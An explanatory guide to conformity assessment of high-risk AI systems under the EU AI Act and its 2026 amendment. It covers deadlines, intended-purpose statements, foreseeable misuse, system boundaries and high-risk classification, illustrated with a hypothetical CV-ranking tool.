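# Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems: intended purpose, scope and human oversight

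## What conformity assessment is and when it becomes mandatory

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the maker of a product shows that it meets its legal requirements. In the European Union, makers of toys, lifts and medical devices have followed such procedures for decades. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends the idea to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I of the Act), or if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a listed use.

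The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI" and called the 2026 amendment below, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. As of December 2026, nobody has to carry out a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

### The product-safety model

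European product-safety law divides the work between legislators, standards bodies and manufacturers. The legislature sets essential requirements in general terms, such as that a toy must not choke a child. Standards bodies, which include engineers, companies and other interested groups, then write the technical details, such as how small a part may be and how to measure it. The manufacturer tests the product, keeps the evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. For most products, no official looks at the file before the first sale. National market surveillance authorities, which inspect goods on the market, can demand the file afterwards and order the manufacturer to correct or withdraw the product.

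Under Article 3(24) of the AI Act, a provider uses the CE marking to indicate that its system conforms. The marking is the provider's own statement, not the official approval people often take it for, and the provider is responsible if it is false.

This arrangement keeps the law short and lets the technical detail change without a new vote in Parliament. It also puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the product best but has the most to gain from a favourable answer. AI is harder to assess because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Engineers can agree on a small cylinder to represent a child's throat, but it is much less clear what measurement would represent a fair chance at a job.

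### Who does what, and what they have to show

Suppose a company of forty people in Ghent writes software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for a vacancy, and a supermarket chain buys it to decide whom to interview. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full amended Act, which defines their roles in Article 3. The company is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and not for personal purposes. If the chain had built the tool for its own recruiters, it would be both provider and deployer, since "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

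A provider in Toronto that sells the tool in the Union has the same duties as one in Ghent. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union when someone uses the system's output in the Union. Some other countries have begun to write comparable rules. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, passed in December 2025, requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before use, while South Korea's AI Basic Act sets duties for "high-impact" AI but only encourages certification.

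The assessment may also involve a conformity assessment body, which tests, certifies or inspects as a third party. Such a body becomes a notified body once a national authority has designated it and notified it to the Commission and the other member states. The Ghent company will probably never hire one, because for most Annex III uses the provider assesses its own system.

Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment itself as "the process of demonstrating whether" a high-risk system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2. The definition ties the exercise to a closed list. Whether the ranking tool saves recruiters time, or finds better cashiers than they would have found alone, is not on it. The list runs from Article 9 to Article 15:

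- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data:** the provider uses training, validation and testing data that suit the intended purpose, and examines them for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** the provider draws up, before release, the file that shows how the system complies.
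- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system logs events automatically while it runs.
- **Article 13, transparency:** the provider gives deployers instructions that let them interpret the output and use it properly.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** the design lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system reaches an appropriate level of each and keeps it.

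In practice, the assessment is slightly broader than its definition. It also covers the provider's quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to keep its work in order, even though that duty is in Article 17 and therefore in Section 3. When national delegations asked about this, the Commission replied that it regards Article 17 as one of the essential requirements too. The 2026 amendment now expressly includes the quality management system in the assessment of Annex I products.

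### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

None of the seven articles sets a specific threshold for compliance. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't define what level is appropriate for a tool that ranks cashiers. A provider can decide the level itself and justify it, or it can follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal.

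Citation gives the standard its legal effect. A briefing from the European Parliament (2025) quotes the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, as saying that systems developed in accordance with a cited standard enjoy a "legal presumption of conformity". An authority that doubts such a system must show that it falls short despite following the standard. Without a standard, the provider has to argue from the text of the Act alone. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on data creates no presumption about human oversight.

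Following a standard is voluntary, as the European Commission reminded national delegations in its slides for the Council, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). This freedom may be of little use to a small provider, because developing and defending its own method for each article is expensive. Some makers of Annex I products have a stronger reason to want standards. The law for their product lets them skip the outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards, but they may do so only if standards, or the substitute "common specifications", also cover every requirement in Section 2 of the AI Act.

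The standards are late: the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for them in May 2023 and wanted them by 30 April 2025. It cited the first one, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, only in October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* by Ingenieros.es. These texts will settle much of what the law demands in practice, so it matters who writes them and how. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, raised this issue on 27 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she addressed the Commission because it commissions the standards, though it does not write them.

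### The dates, and why the legislature moved them

As adopted in 2024, the Act made conformity assessment mandatory from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The amended Article 113 postpones these dates to **2 December 2027** for Annex III uses and **2 August 2028** for Annex I products. The Ghent company's tool falls under Annex III, so the company has sixteen more months.

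The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to two delays in the 2026 amendment's recitals, which set out the reasons for it. Standards, common specifications and guidance were not ready in time, and neither were the national authorities that have to run the system. They concluded that keeping the old date would have put the rules' effective start at risk and raised compliance costs without good reason. The European Commission had heard similar concerns in its consultations before it proposed the amendment in November 2025, along with complaints that member states were slow to designate conformity assessment bodies.

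The record supports the second complaint. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. About a year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, while entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still subject to a final national decision. A missing notification does not prove that a country has no inspectors, but most of the other countries seem unlikely to have a working inspectorate.

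The Commission had proposed that the rules start some months after it decided that enough standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and Council dropped this trigger and kept the end dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but the start no longer depends on the standards and guidance whose absence justified the delay. The rules apply on 2 December 2027 even if important standards are still missing. In its slides of December 2025, the Commission said it would publish guidelines to bridge the gap. Under Recital 40, the Commission should also have its support measures ready in due time, though a recital creates no enforceable duty.

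Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old start date.

### Why Article 43 already applies and has nothing to apply to

Chapter III of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, has five sections. The 2026 amendment postponed the first three, which cover the classification of systems, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone Section 5, which contains the conformity assessment procedures in Article 43. On a literal reading, Article 43 has therefore applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026, even though the requirements were postponed.

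Article 43 describes the conformity assessment procedure, but nobody has to carry it out yet because the provisions it depends on are in the postponed sections. Article 6, in Section 1, determines which systems are high-risk. Section 2 contains the requirements they are assessed against. Article 16, in Section 3, obliges providers to put their systems through the procedure before release.

The Commission reasons the same way. In its slides of December 2025, it states that no AI system counts as high-risk as long as Section 1 does not apply, and that duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply but have no practical effect, since nobody is yet subject to them. It gives Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions, as its example and does not mention Article 43. The slides predate the final text, but the adopted amendment postpones the same three sections, so the argument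 still applies.

Two later documents support the same reading. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat Article 6 "and the corresponding obligations" as moving together to the new dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, revised after the amendment, lists the rules that authorities began to enforce on 2 August 2026 (those on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy) and places high-risk systems only under 2027 and 2028. Neither document binds a court, and the draft guidelines state that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the opposing case is hard to argue, because it would have to treat a system as high-risk at a time when no rule makes any system high-risk.

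Leaving Section 5 in force lets the Commission cite standards under it and lets assessors prepare. For instance, notified bodies that already assess products under the laws in Annex I may also assess the AI in those products for a transitional period if they meet certain conditions. But they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, half a year before the rules for such products start.

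### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems that reached the market before the rules start to apply only if their design changes significantly from that date on. According to Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, a system's market date is the date on which the first unit of its type and model lawfully reached the Union market. Later units of the same type and model share the exemption and need no additional certification, as long as the design remains unchanged.

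If the Ghent company sells its first licence on 1 November 2027, it can still sell the same version to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. If it launches on 10 January 2028, it must have one before the launch. If it launches in November 2027 and significantly changes the design the following spring, the exemption ends and all the duties of a provider apply, including conformity assessment.

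The recital's term "units" suits lifts better than software, because a provider that retrains its ranking model every few months will find it harder than a lift maker to show that the design has not changed. The rule also rewards providers for launching early and then leaving the product unchanged, even though its mistakes ought to be corrected.

For the cut-off date, Article 111(2) now refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but the sections of Chapter III start to apply at different times, and the three relevant here start on two different dates. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, takes the cut-off to be each category's own new date. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, likewise gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Recital 39 supports this reading because it describes the grace period as covering systems released before "the relevant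 provisions" apply.

The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by **2 August 2030**, even if the design has not changed. If Ghent's city council licensed the November 2027 version to rank applicants for its own jobs, both the council and the company would have to meet that deadline, while the supermarket chain could keep using the identical software under the exemption.

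Some other sources give different dates. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version from late August 2026, gave the new start dates correctly but kept 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems and gave 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities. In the Act, 31 December 2030 applies to components of certain large EU-wide databases. The deadline for public authorities is 2 August 2030 in the Official Journal, which is the authoritative text.

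## Writing the intended purpose and the limits of use

Suppose the Ghent company trained its ranking tool on applications for office jobs in administration, bookkeeping and customer service. The supermarket chain hires for these jobs at its head office, but it hires far more cashiers, and nothing in the software stops a recruiter from loading cashiers' CVs. Before the Ghent company assesses the tool, it has to state in writing whether the tool is also meant for ranking cashiers. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is assessed against its intended purpose, so the same code may pass for bookkeepers but fail for cashiers.

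### The definition in Article 3(12)

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use. For the ranking tool, the use is ranking applicants, the context might be hiring office staff in Belgium, and one condition might be that the recruiter has had training.

Similar software can be high-risk in one context and not in another. In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission describes software that compares a jobseeker's CV with vacancies and shows the best matches only to the jobseeker. The Commission does not class this software as high-risk, because the jobseeker runs it and the employer has no control over it. Software that matches CVs and vacancies for an employment agency's caseworkers is high-risk, even if it only produces a list of suggested postings.

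The definition ties the intended purpose to four kinds of evidence: the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements, and the technical documentation. The founders' intentions don't count unless they wrote or said them somewhere. Deployers get the instructions and anyone can read the sales material, while the technical documentation usually stays with the provider until an authority asks for it. "Statements" is the least precise of the four terms. The Act's phrase is "promotional or sales materials and statements", which may cover only statements made to sell something. In the draft, the European Commission quotes the phrase with a comma before "and statements". On that reading, a conference talk or a support email might also count, so a careful provider will assume that they do.

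The provider defines the intended purpose before anyone uses the system. If the chain uses it to rank cashiers anyway, the purpose the company assessed stays the same. But a deployer who uses a system for a new high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties.

The 2026 amendment left the definition alone and leaned on it elsewhere. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the new definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. A component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Its mere presence in a regulated product is not enough. (A component whose failure endangers people still counts, whatever its purpose.)

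### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Most of it happens for convenience rather than through deliberate abuse. A recruiter with 120 applications and one free afternoon reads the top ten and rejects the rest unread. A shop manager tries the tool on cashiers because the chain has already paid for the licence. Misuse can also result from the interaction of two programs, as when the chain's applicant-tracking software picks up the tool's scores and sends a rejection to everyone below 50.

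The Act requires less of a provider for foreseeable misuse than for intended use. For the intended purpose, the Ghent company has to show that the tool meets every requirement in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter. For foreseeable misuse, it has to evaluate the risks and take measures against them (Article 9), warn deployers about them (Article 13) and design human oversight with them in mind (Article 14). The company doesn't have to show that the tool ranks cashiers accurately, but it has to consider what happens to cashiers when somebody uses it to rank them. It could respond by adding an on-screen warning or blocking vacancies outside office work.

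Providers have a reason to write the intended purpose narrowly, because each awkward use they classify as misuse spares them a set of tests. The law limits this by counting sales material as evidence of the intended purpose, since a company that excludes a profitable use on paper will usually still want to sell the system for it.

### What depends on the statement

Under Article 8 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in light of their intended purpose and the state of the art. Several of the articles that follow also refer to the intended purpose explicitly.

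Under Article 10, training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, they must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A set of applications to Belgian offices can represent applicants for Belgian office jobs. If the stated purpose is only "recruitment", nobody can meaningfully judge whether the same data are representative, because the relevant group of applicants is undefined.

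Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The acceptable error rate also depends on that purpose. An error rate that is acceptable for a tool that ranks CVs for a recruiter to read may be too high for one that rejects CVs before anyone reads them.

Deployers also depend on the statement. Article 13 requires the provider to put the purpose in the instructions for use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the purpose. Recital 72 adds that deployers should learn about "intended and precluded uses", so a statement that lists only the intended uses is incomplete.

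The provider writes the intended purpose and then assesses its own system against it. A ladder maker does the same when it chooses the load a ladder will carry and prints it on the side. But buyers of software that scores people, unlike buyers of ladders, often can't see even roughly what the product is for.

### A vague statement and a precise one

The Act contains no template for the statement. Its contents follow from the duties above: whatever the assessor needs to know in order to choose data, tests and safeguards has to be in it. Here is a version that the company's marketing department might write:

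> Our AI platform helps organisations find the right talent faster and make better, fairer decisions about people.

An assessor could time whether recruitment gets faster, but speed is not a requirement of the Act. "Fairer" has no comparison, and "decisions about people" could include promotions and dismissals, for which the company has no data at all. Now suppose the company writes this instead:

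> Version 3.2 of the tool ranks the applicants for one vacancy by how well their CVs match requirements that a recruiter has entered. It is for office vacancies (administration, bookkeeping, customer service) with 20 to 300 applicants each, at employers in Belgium. It affects the applicants, including those with foreign diplomas or career breaks. Its users are recruiters who have completed the provider's half-day course. It reads CVs in Dutch or French, as PDF or Word files, and uses no other information about the applicant. It returns a score from 0 to 100, a ranked list, and the CV passages that affected the score most. Recruiters use the list in deciding whom to invite to a first interview. They make that decision themselves, may depart from the ranking, and read an applicant's CV before rejecting them. The tool is not for other kinds of vacancy, for promoting or dismissing existing staff,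 for CVs in other languages, or for rejecting anyone automatically.

Almost every phrase in it gives an assessor something to look up or test, though it is dull to read and would not work as marketing.

| What the statement fixes | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Task and jobs: ranking for office vacancies | Whether the training and test data come from office vacancies, and whether all three kinds of job appear in them |
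| Affected people: applicants, including those with foreign diplomas or career breaks | Whether the company measured errors for these groups separately |
| Users: recruiters with half a day's training | Whether the course exists, and whether an account works without it |
| Setting: Belgian employers, 20 to 300 applicants | Whether the tests include vacancies near both limits |
| Inputs and languages: Dutch or French CVs, PDF or Word | What happens to a scanned page, a photograph or a CV in English |
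| Decision: invitation to a first interview | Whether the company measured accuracy against a sensible standard for that decision, and not against, say, salary five years later |
| Human's role: reading a CV before rejecting | Whether the software lets a recruiter reject an applicant whose CV nobody has opened |
| Excluded uses | Whether the software blocks or flags them, and whether the sales pages respect them |

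The sentence about the recruiter describes a condition of use and does not make the tool any less high-risk. The European Commission writes in the draft guidelines that human involvement cannot change the purpose or area in which a system is intended to be used, so a provider can't lower the classification just by requiring a human to take part.

Some exclusions are worthless however clearly the provider writes them. A recruiter can see that a CV is in English and set it aside, but usually can't see that an applicant has a disability, so nobody could follow the instruction "not suitable for ranking applicants with disabilities". It would also exclude people whom the tool is bound to rank, because they apply for office jobs like everyone else. If the tool works badly for them, the provider needs to fix the tool rather than redraft its intended purpose.

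By defining the intended purpose precisely, the company gives up the cashiers, who might have been most of its business with the chain. It also has less freedom to change the purpose after release, since a change can require a new assessment. A small company will be tempted to define the purpose more broadly, and a slightly broader purpose is reasonable. It could include Dutch employers from the start if it has the data, but including uses it can't support with data only adds to what it has to prove.

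### Fixing what the assessment covers

Besides stating the intended purpose, the provider has to define which software belongs to the system. Software has no physical boundary, and one customer's "tool" may include three programs that another customer never installed. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, therefore calls for the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the forms in which the provider supplies it, its interaction with outside hardware and software, and the interface that the deployer sees.

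Suppose version 3.2 has four parts. The first uses an outside supplier's language model to extract text from a CV and sort it into fields such as education and experience. The second computes the score, the third picks out the passages that explain it, and the fourth is the recruiter's screen. The provider can't assess the scoring part alone, because the European Commission treats several AI systems as one where their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The extraction part by itself resembles one of the Commission's examples of an exempt system, which organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. But an exemption for one part doesn't apply if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. The Commission says it wants to prevent providers from avoiding the high-risk classification by splitting a system up.

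This also matters in practice, because if the extraction part misreads French diplomas, even a flawless scoring model will rank French-speaking applicants too low. Testing the scoring model on clean data will never reveal the error.

The boundary can also be too wide. The Commission accepts that procedural functions stay eligible for exemption if they are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence the case. Suppose the company also sells a calendar assistant that offers interview times. An assistant that works only from people's diaries is a separate product, and the Commission gives interview scheduling as an example of an exempt task. If the assistant offered the best slots to the applicants with the highest scores, it would belong inside the boundary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts software that routes interview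 scheduling by applicants' attributes among the high-risk recruitment uses.

Configurable settings multiply the work of assessment. If a customer can adjust the weights of four criteria, such as education and years of experience, and each weight has five settings, version 3.2 is in effect 625 ranking tools. The company can test the extremes and a sample in between and explain why that is enough, or it can remove some of the settings. It should not assess only the default configuration and ship the other 624 unexamined. An option to show only the top ten applicants also needs to be assessed, because it changes what the recruiter sees and therefore the recruiter's role in oversight.

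For each interface, the company has to document what passes between the tool and the other system, and what may happen to it there. The chain's applicant-tracking software is not part of the tool, but the connection that delivers scores to it is. Since automatic rejection is a foreseeable misuse and the company can't control what its customers build, it might use that connection to send a ranked list with links to the CVs instead of the bare scores.

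### Broad presentation and disclaimers in the draft guidelines

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Paragraphs 10 to 13 cover the intended purpose, both for regulated products and for the uses listed in Annex III. The consultation on the draft ended on 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), noted a week later that the guidelines were still a draft, although the Commission had by then adopted its final guidelines on transparency. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by the first week of December, so the May text is still the one to work from, though it may change.

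Much of the European Commission's guidance is predictable from Article 3(12). In paragraph 11, the Commission wants providers to describe the envisaged use and the system's functions without ambiguity about scope, and each context if there are several. Under paragraph 13, providers make the judgement themselves, supervised by market surveillance authorities, and can consult the Commission's AI Act service desk if in doubt.

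Paragraph 12 goes further for systems with several purposes and general-purpose systems. If the provider's materials present such a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the intended purpose to include those uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant materials go beyond those in Article 3(12) and include contracts, terms of service and usage policies.

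In the Commission's view, a statement that high-risk uses are excluded is not enough if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" in effect provide for or promote them. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. For example, a clause in the terms of service that forbids use in recruitment will not outweigh a home page that promotes the system for that use.

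The Commission's statements on foreseeable use are in some tension. Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later the Commission treats foreseeability as a reason to include a use in that purpose. The passages are consistent if the provider's own materials determine which foreseeable uses are included. A foreseeable use remains misuse if the provider has coherently excluded it, but becomes part of the purpose if a broad presentation leaves it open. On this reading, a provider can't gain by failing to mention a use it can foresee.

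Critics could reply that the definition covers uses the provider has *specified*, and that failing to exclude a use is not the same as specifying it. This objection would have force if providers had to list every high-risk use they do not intend, but the Commission doesn't seem to require that. In a footnote on recruitment, it writes that a system for comparing tender offers is not high-risk merely because it could in theory assess an offer from a self-employed person, provided it does not in practice select or evaluate the person instead of the proposal. Being capable of a high-risk use therefore makes a system high-risk only if the provider also presents it broadly, and a provider who tells every kind of customer that a product is good for everything has arguably specified many uses. The Court of Justice may still interpret the definition differently.

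### How the documents come to contradict each other

When a company's documents mislead an inspector, it is often because different people wrote them at different times, and rarely because the company intended it. For example, an engineer might write the technical file in March, a lawyer might adapt the terms of service from a template, and somebody in sales might write a headline in September.

For the Ghent company, the headline could be "Read ten CVs, not a hundred and twenty". This contradicts the purpose statement, under which the recruiter reads an applicant's CV before rejecting them. At two minutes each, a recruiter who follows the instructions still spends four hours reading 120 CVs, but gets them in a better order. Following the advertisement instead would save more than three and a half hours, and the recruiter would reject 110 people without reading their CVs. Customers will pay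 for a tool they can use that way, and an inspector who reads the advertisement has good evidence that the company intended this use. The company then has to drop the headline or assess the tool as one that in effect rejects people, which raises much harder questions about accuracy and oversight.

Customer stories do similar damage. If the chain is pleased with its experiment on cashiers and the company publishes the story on its website, the company has promoted a use that its technical file excludes. Product menus can cause the same problem. A developer might add German to the list of options because the language model used for extraction can read it, even though nobody has tested the system on a German CV.

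Other statements are consistent but fail to identify a use. For example, "uses natural language processing to analyse documents" only describes a technique, and "improves the quality of hiring" only describes a hoped-for result. A list of forbidden uses is also weak if the company has no measures to prevent them, particularly if its own usage records show that customers regularly use the system in those ways.

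The remedy is tedious but inexpensive. Someone outside the sales team collects everything the company has published or sent to customers, including demonstration scripts and resellers' pages, and marks each use the material describes or implies. They then compare those uses with the intended purpose stated in the technical file. Where the two differ, the company has to change one of them before the assessment starts.

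### General-purpose systems and agents

The ranking tool does one job, whereas a general-purpose assistant drafts letters, summarises reports and answers questions about whatever file a user gives it. If a recruiter gives it forty CVs and asks for the best five, it will probably select them. An AI agent plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen and rank applicants, book interviews through a calendar, draft rejection emails and hold a first screening conversation by chat. The Act has no separate category for agents, which meet its definition of an AI system.

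The objection to a purpose-based law is that it assumes the provider knows the use in advance. The provider of a general-purpose assistant can write a statement that covers everything, which gives an assessor nothing to test, or one that covers only a few harmless uses and that everybody knows is false. Agents add another difficulty because the user supplies only the goal. An agent told to "fill this vacancy" may rank the applicants because ranking is a sensible step, even though neither the provider nor the user mentioned it. Nannini and colleagues report a broader version of this objection from the legal literature, which is that the Act assumes discrete products, static risks and fixed roles, and that these assumptions fit poorly with systems that adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools. They also cite The Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded that the technical standards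 now being prepared "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

The paper's own reply is that the law regulates uses, which can be described even when an agent's steps cannot. The relevant facts are the domain in which the agent works, the kind of external action it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties, even if both run on the same model with the same architecture. The paper concludes that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

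For an agent sold for a particular field, this reply seems to me to be largely right.

Under this approach, the provider lists everything the agent is able to do, which the provider controls, rather than everything users might ask for, which nobody can list. If the Ghent company built an agent that could read applications but had no permission to send email, the agent could not reject anyone by itself, whatever steps it planned. But Nannini and colleagues also concede part of the objection. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, so those agents fail under the law as it stands.

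The intended purpose is harder to define for platforms that customers can use for any task. According to Nannini and colleagues, operators of these platforms can either restrict the purpose by contract and technical means, for instance by excluding employment, credit and healthcare, or design for the strictest regulatory tier that is foreseeable. An operator that does neither risks taking on a provider's duties, or at least a duty to assist, if a customer puts the platform to a high-risk use.

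Designing a truly general system for the strictest tier is close to impossible, because the provider would need representative data and suitable tests for ranking job applicants, grading exams, scoring borrowers and every other listed use it had not excluded. Most operators will probably restrict the purpose instead, and under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines a clause in the terms is not enough to do this. But technical restrictions are crude. An assistant that refuses to handle CVs would block jobseekers who want to improve their own, a use that the European Commission places outside the high-risk list. It would also fail to stop a recruiter who pastes in the same text and labels it "profiles".

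A successful exclusion also leaves a gap, because the duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse is in Article 9, which applies only to high-risk systems. If the operator keeps recruitment out of the purpose and the system has no other high-risk use, Article 9 does not require the operator to study what happens when recruiters use the system anyway. The responsibility may pass to the employer who repurposes the system, who probably knows much less about it. Paragraph 12 narrows the gap by making exclusions harder to achieve, but it does not address cases where many users ignore a coherent and sincere exclusion.

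Legislators can also base a rule on a system's foreseeable output. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union banned the release of systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Recital 12, the ban covers systems intended for this, and also systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The provider's stated purpose is no defence under this ban. The same test would be difficult to extend to hiring, because a prohibited image is usually recognisable as one, whereas a ranked list of names could be a job shortlist, a quiz result or a football line-up.

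## Deciding whether the system is high-risk and which procedure applies

Once the provider has written down the intended purpose, it can decide whether the AI Act treats the system as high-risk and, if so, which conformity assessment procedure applies. It decides in this order because Article 43 assigns the procedure based on why the system is high-risk. The provider makes both decisions itself, without advance confirmation from an authority.

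Both decisions are fairly quick for the Ghent company's ranking tool. They take more care for software that searches a stadium's camera footage for banned fans and for software that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays. All three are AI systems under Article 3(1) because they infer from their input how to produce an output. A spreadsheet that adds up points using a formula the recruiter wrote probably isn't an AI system, so its maker can skip both decisions.

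### Products and safety components

Article 6(1) deals with products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this provision if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third-party conformity assessment, meaning one that involves an outside body.

Under the definition as narrowed in 2026, a component is a safety component if the provider intends it to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council also added Article 6(1a), which excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

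The change is smaller than it looks, because only the first test, whether the software has a safety function, depends on the provider's intentions. An assessor applies it by reading the instructions and sales material. The second test, whether a fault could be dangerous, requires examining the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. A lift's door control can therefore be a safety component even if the provider describes it as a convenience feature. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of software that tunes a household gas appliance to burn fuel efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only fits the heating schedule to the family's habits is not a safety component, since the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill.

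The new Article 3(14) covers harm to property as well as people, while the new Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. This leaves some doubt about whether a convenience feature that could damage equipment without hurting anyone is high-risk.

Whether the second condition is met depends on the law that covers the product. Most EU product laws take their procedures from a common set of modules, lettered A to H. Under Module A the manufacturer checks its own product, while most of the others involve a notified body at some stage. If the law lets every manufacturer of a product use Module A, an AI system in that product is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if the product's safety depends on it.

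Some laws, including the Toy Safety Regulation of 2025, allow Module A, which involves no outside assessment, for certain products only if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. It is debatable whether such a law "requires" an outside assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that the AI in such a toy can still be high-risk. They note that on a strict reading the law does not require an outside assessment, which would exclude the AI from the high-risk category. But Article 43 sets conditions for makers of high-risk products who want to use this option, and those conditions would never apply if having the option took a product out of the category.

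The European Commission's draft also concludes that manufacturers may choose the procedure, but that their choice doesn't change the risk class. Under the amended Article 43, too, a system can be high-risk even if the manufacturer is free to choose the procedure. Under the new Article 6(1c), a product that needs an outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference doesn't meet the second condition for high-risk status under Article 6(1).

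The 2026 amendment largely removed machinery from this route by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also contains the laws on cars and aircraft. Article 6(1) still determines whether AI in Section B products is high-risk, but the Act's requirements and procedures do not apply to these products directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law through delegated acts (rules it adopts under powers given to it by the legislature), and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a robot arm that stops when its camera detects a person will therefore follow the procedure in machinery law. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the maker can use those written for the AI Act.

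### Listed uses and the four exemptions

Article 6(2) covers only the uses listed under each area of Annex III. The eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) lists recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. The European Commission's first example under this point closely resembles the ranking tool. The system in the example compares CVs with a job description and returns scores and a ranking, which recruiters are free to override.

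A system with a listed use can still escape under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A check for anomalies in a teacher's grading is the Act's own example.
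- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that bear on a claim for benefits.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also rejects any separate test of whether a system is dangerous, so a provider that meets none of the conditions can't argue instead that its system is harmless.

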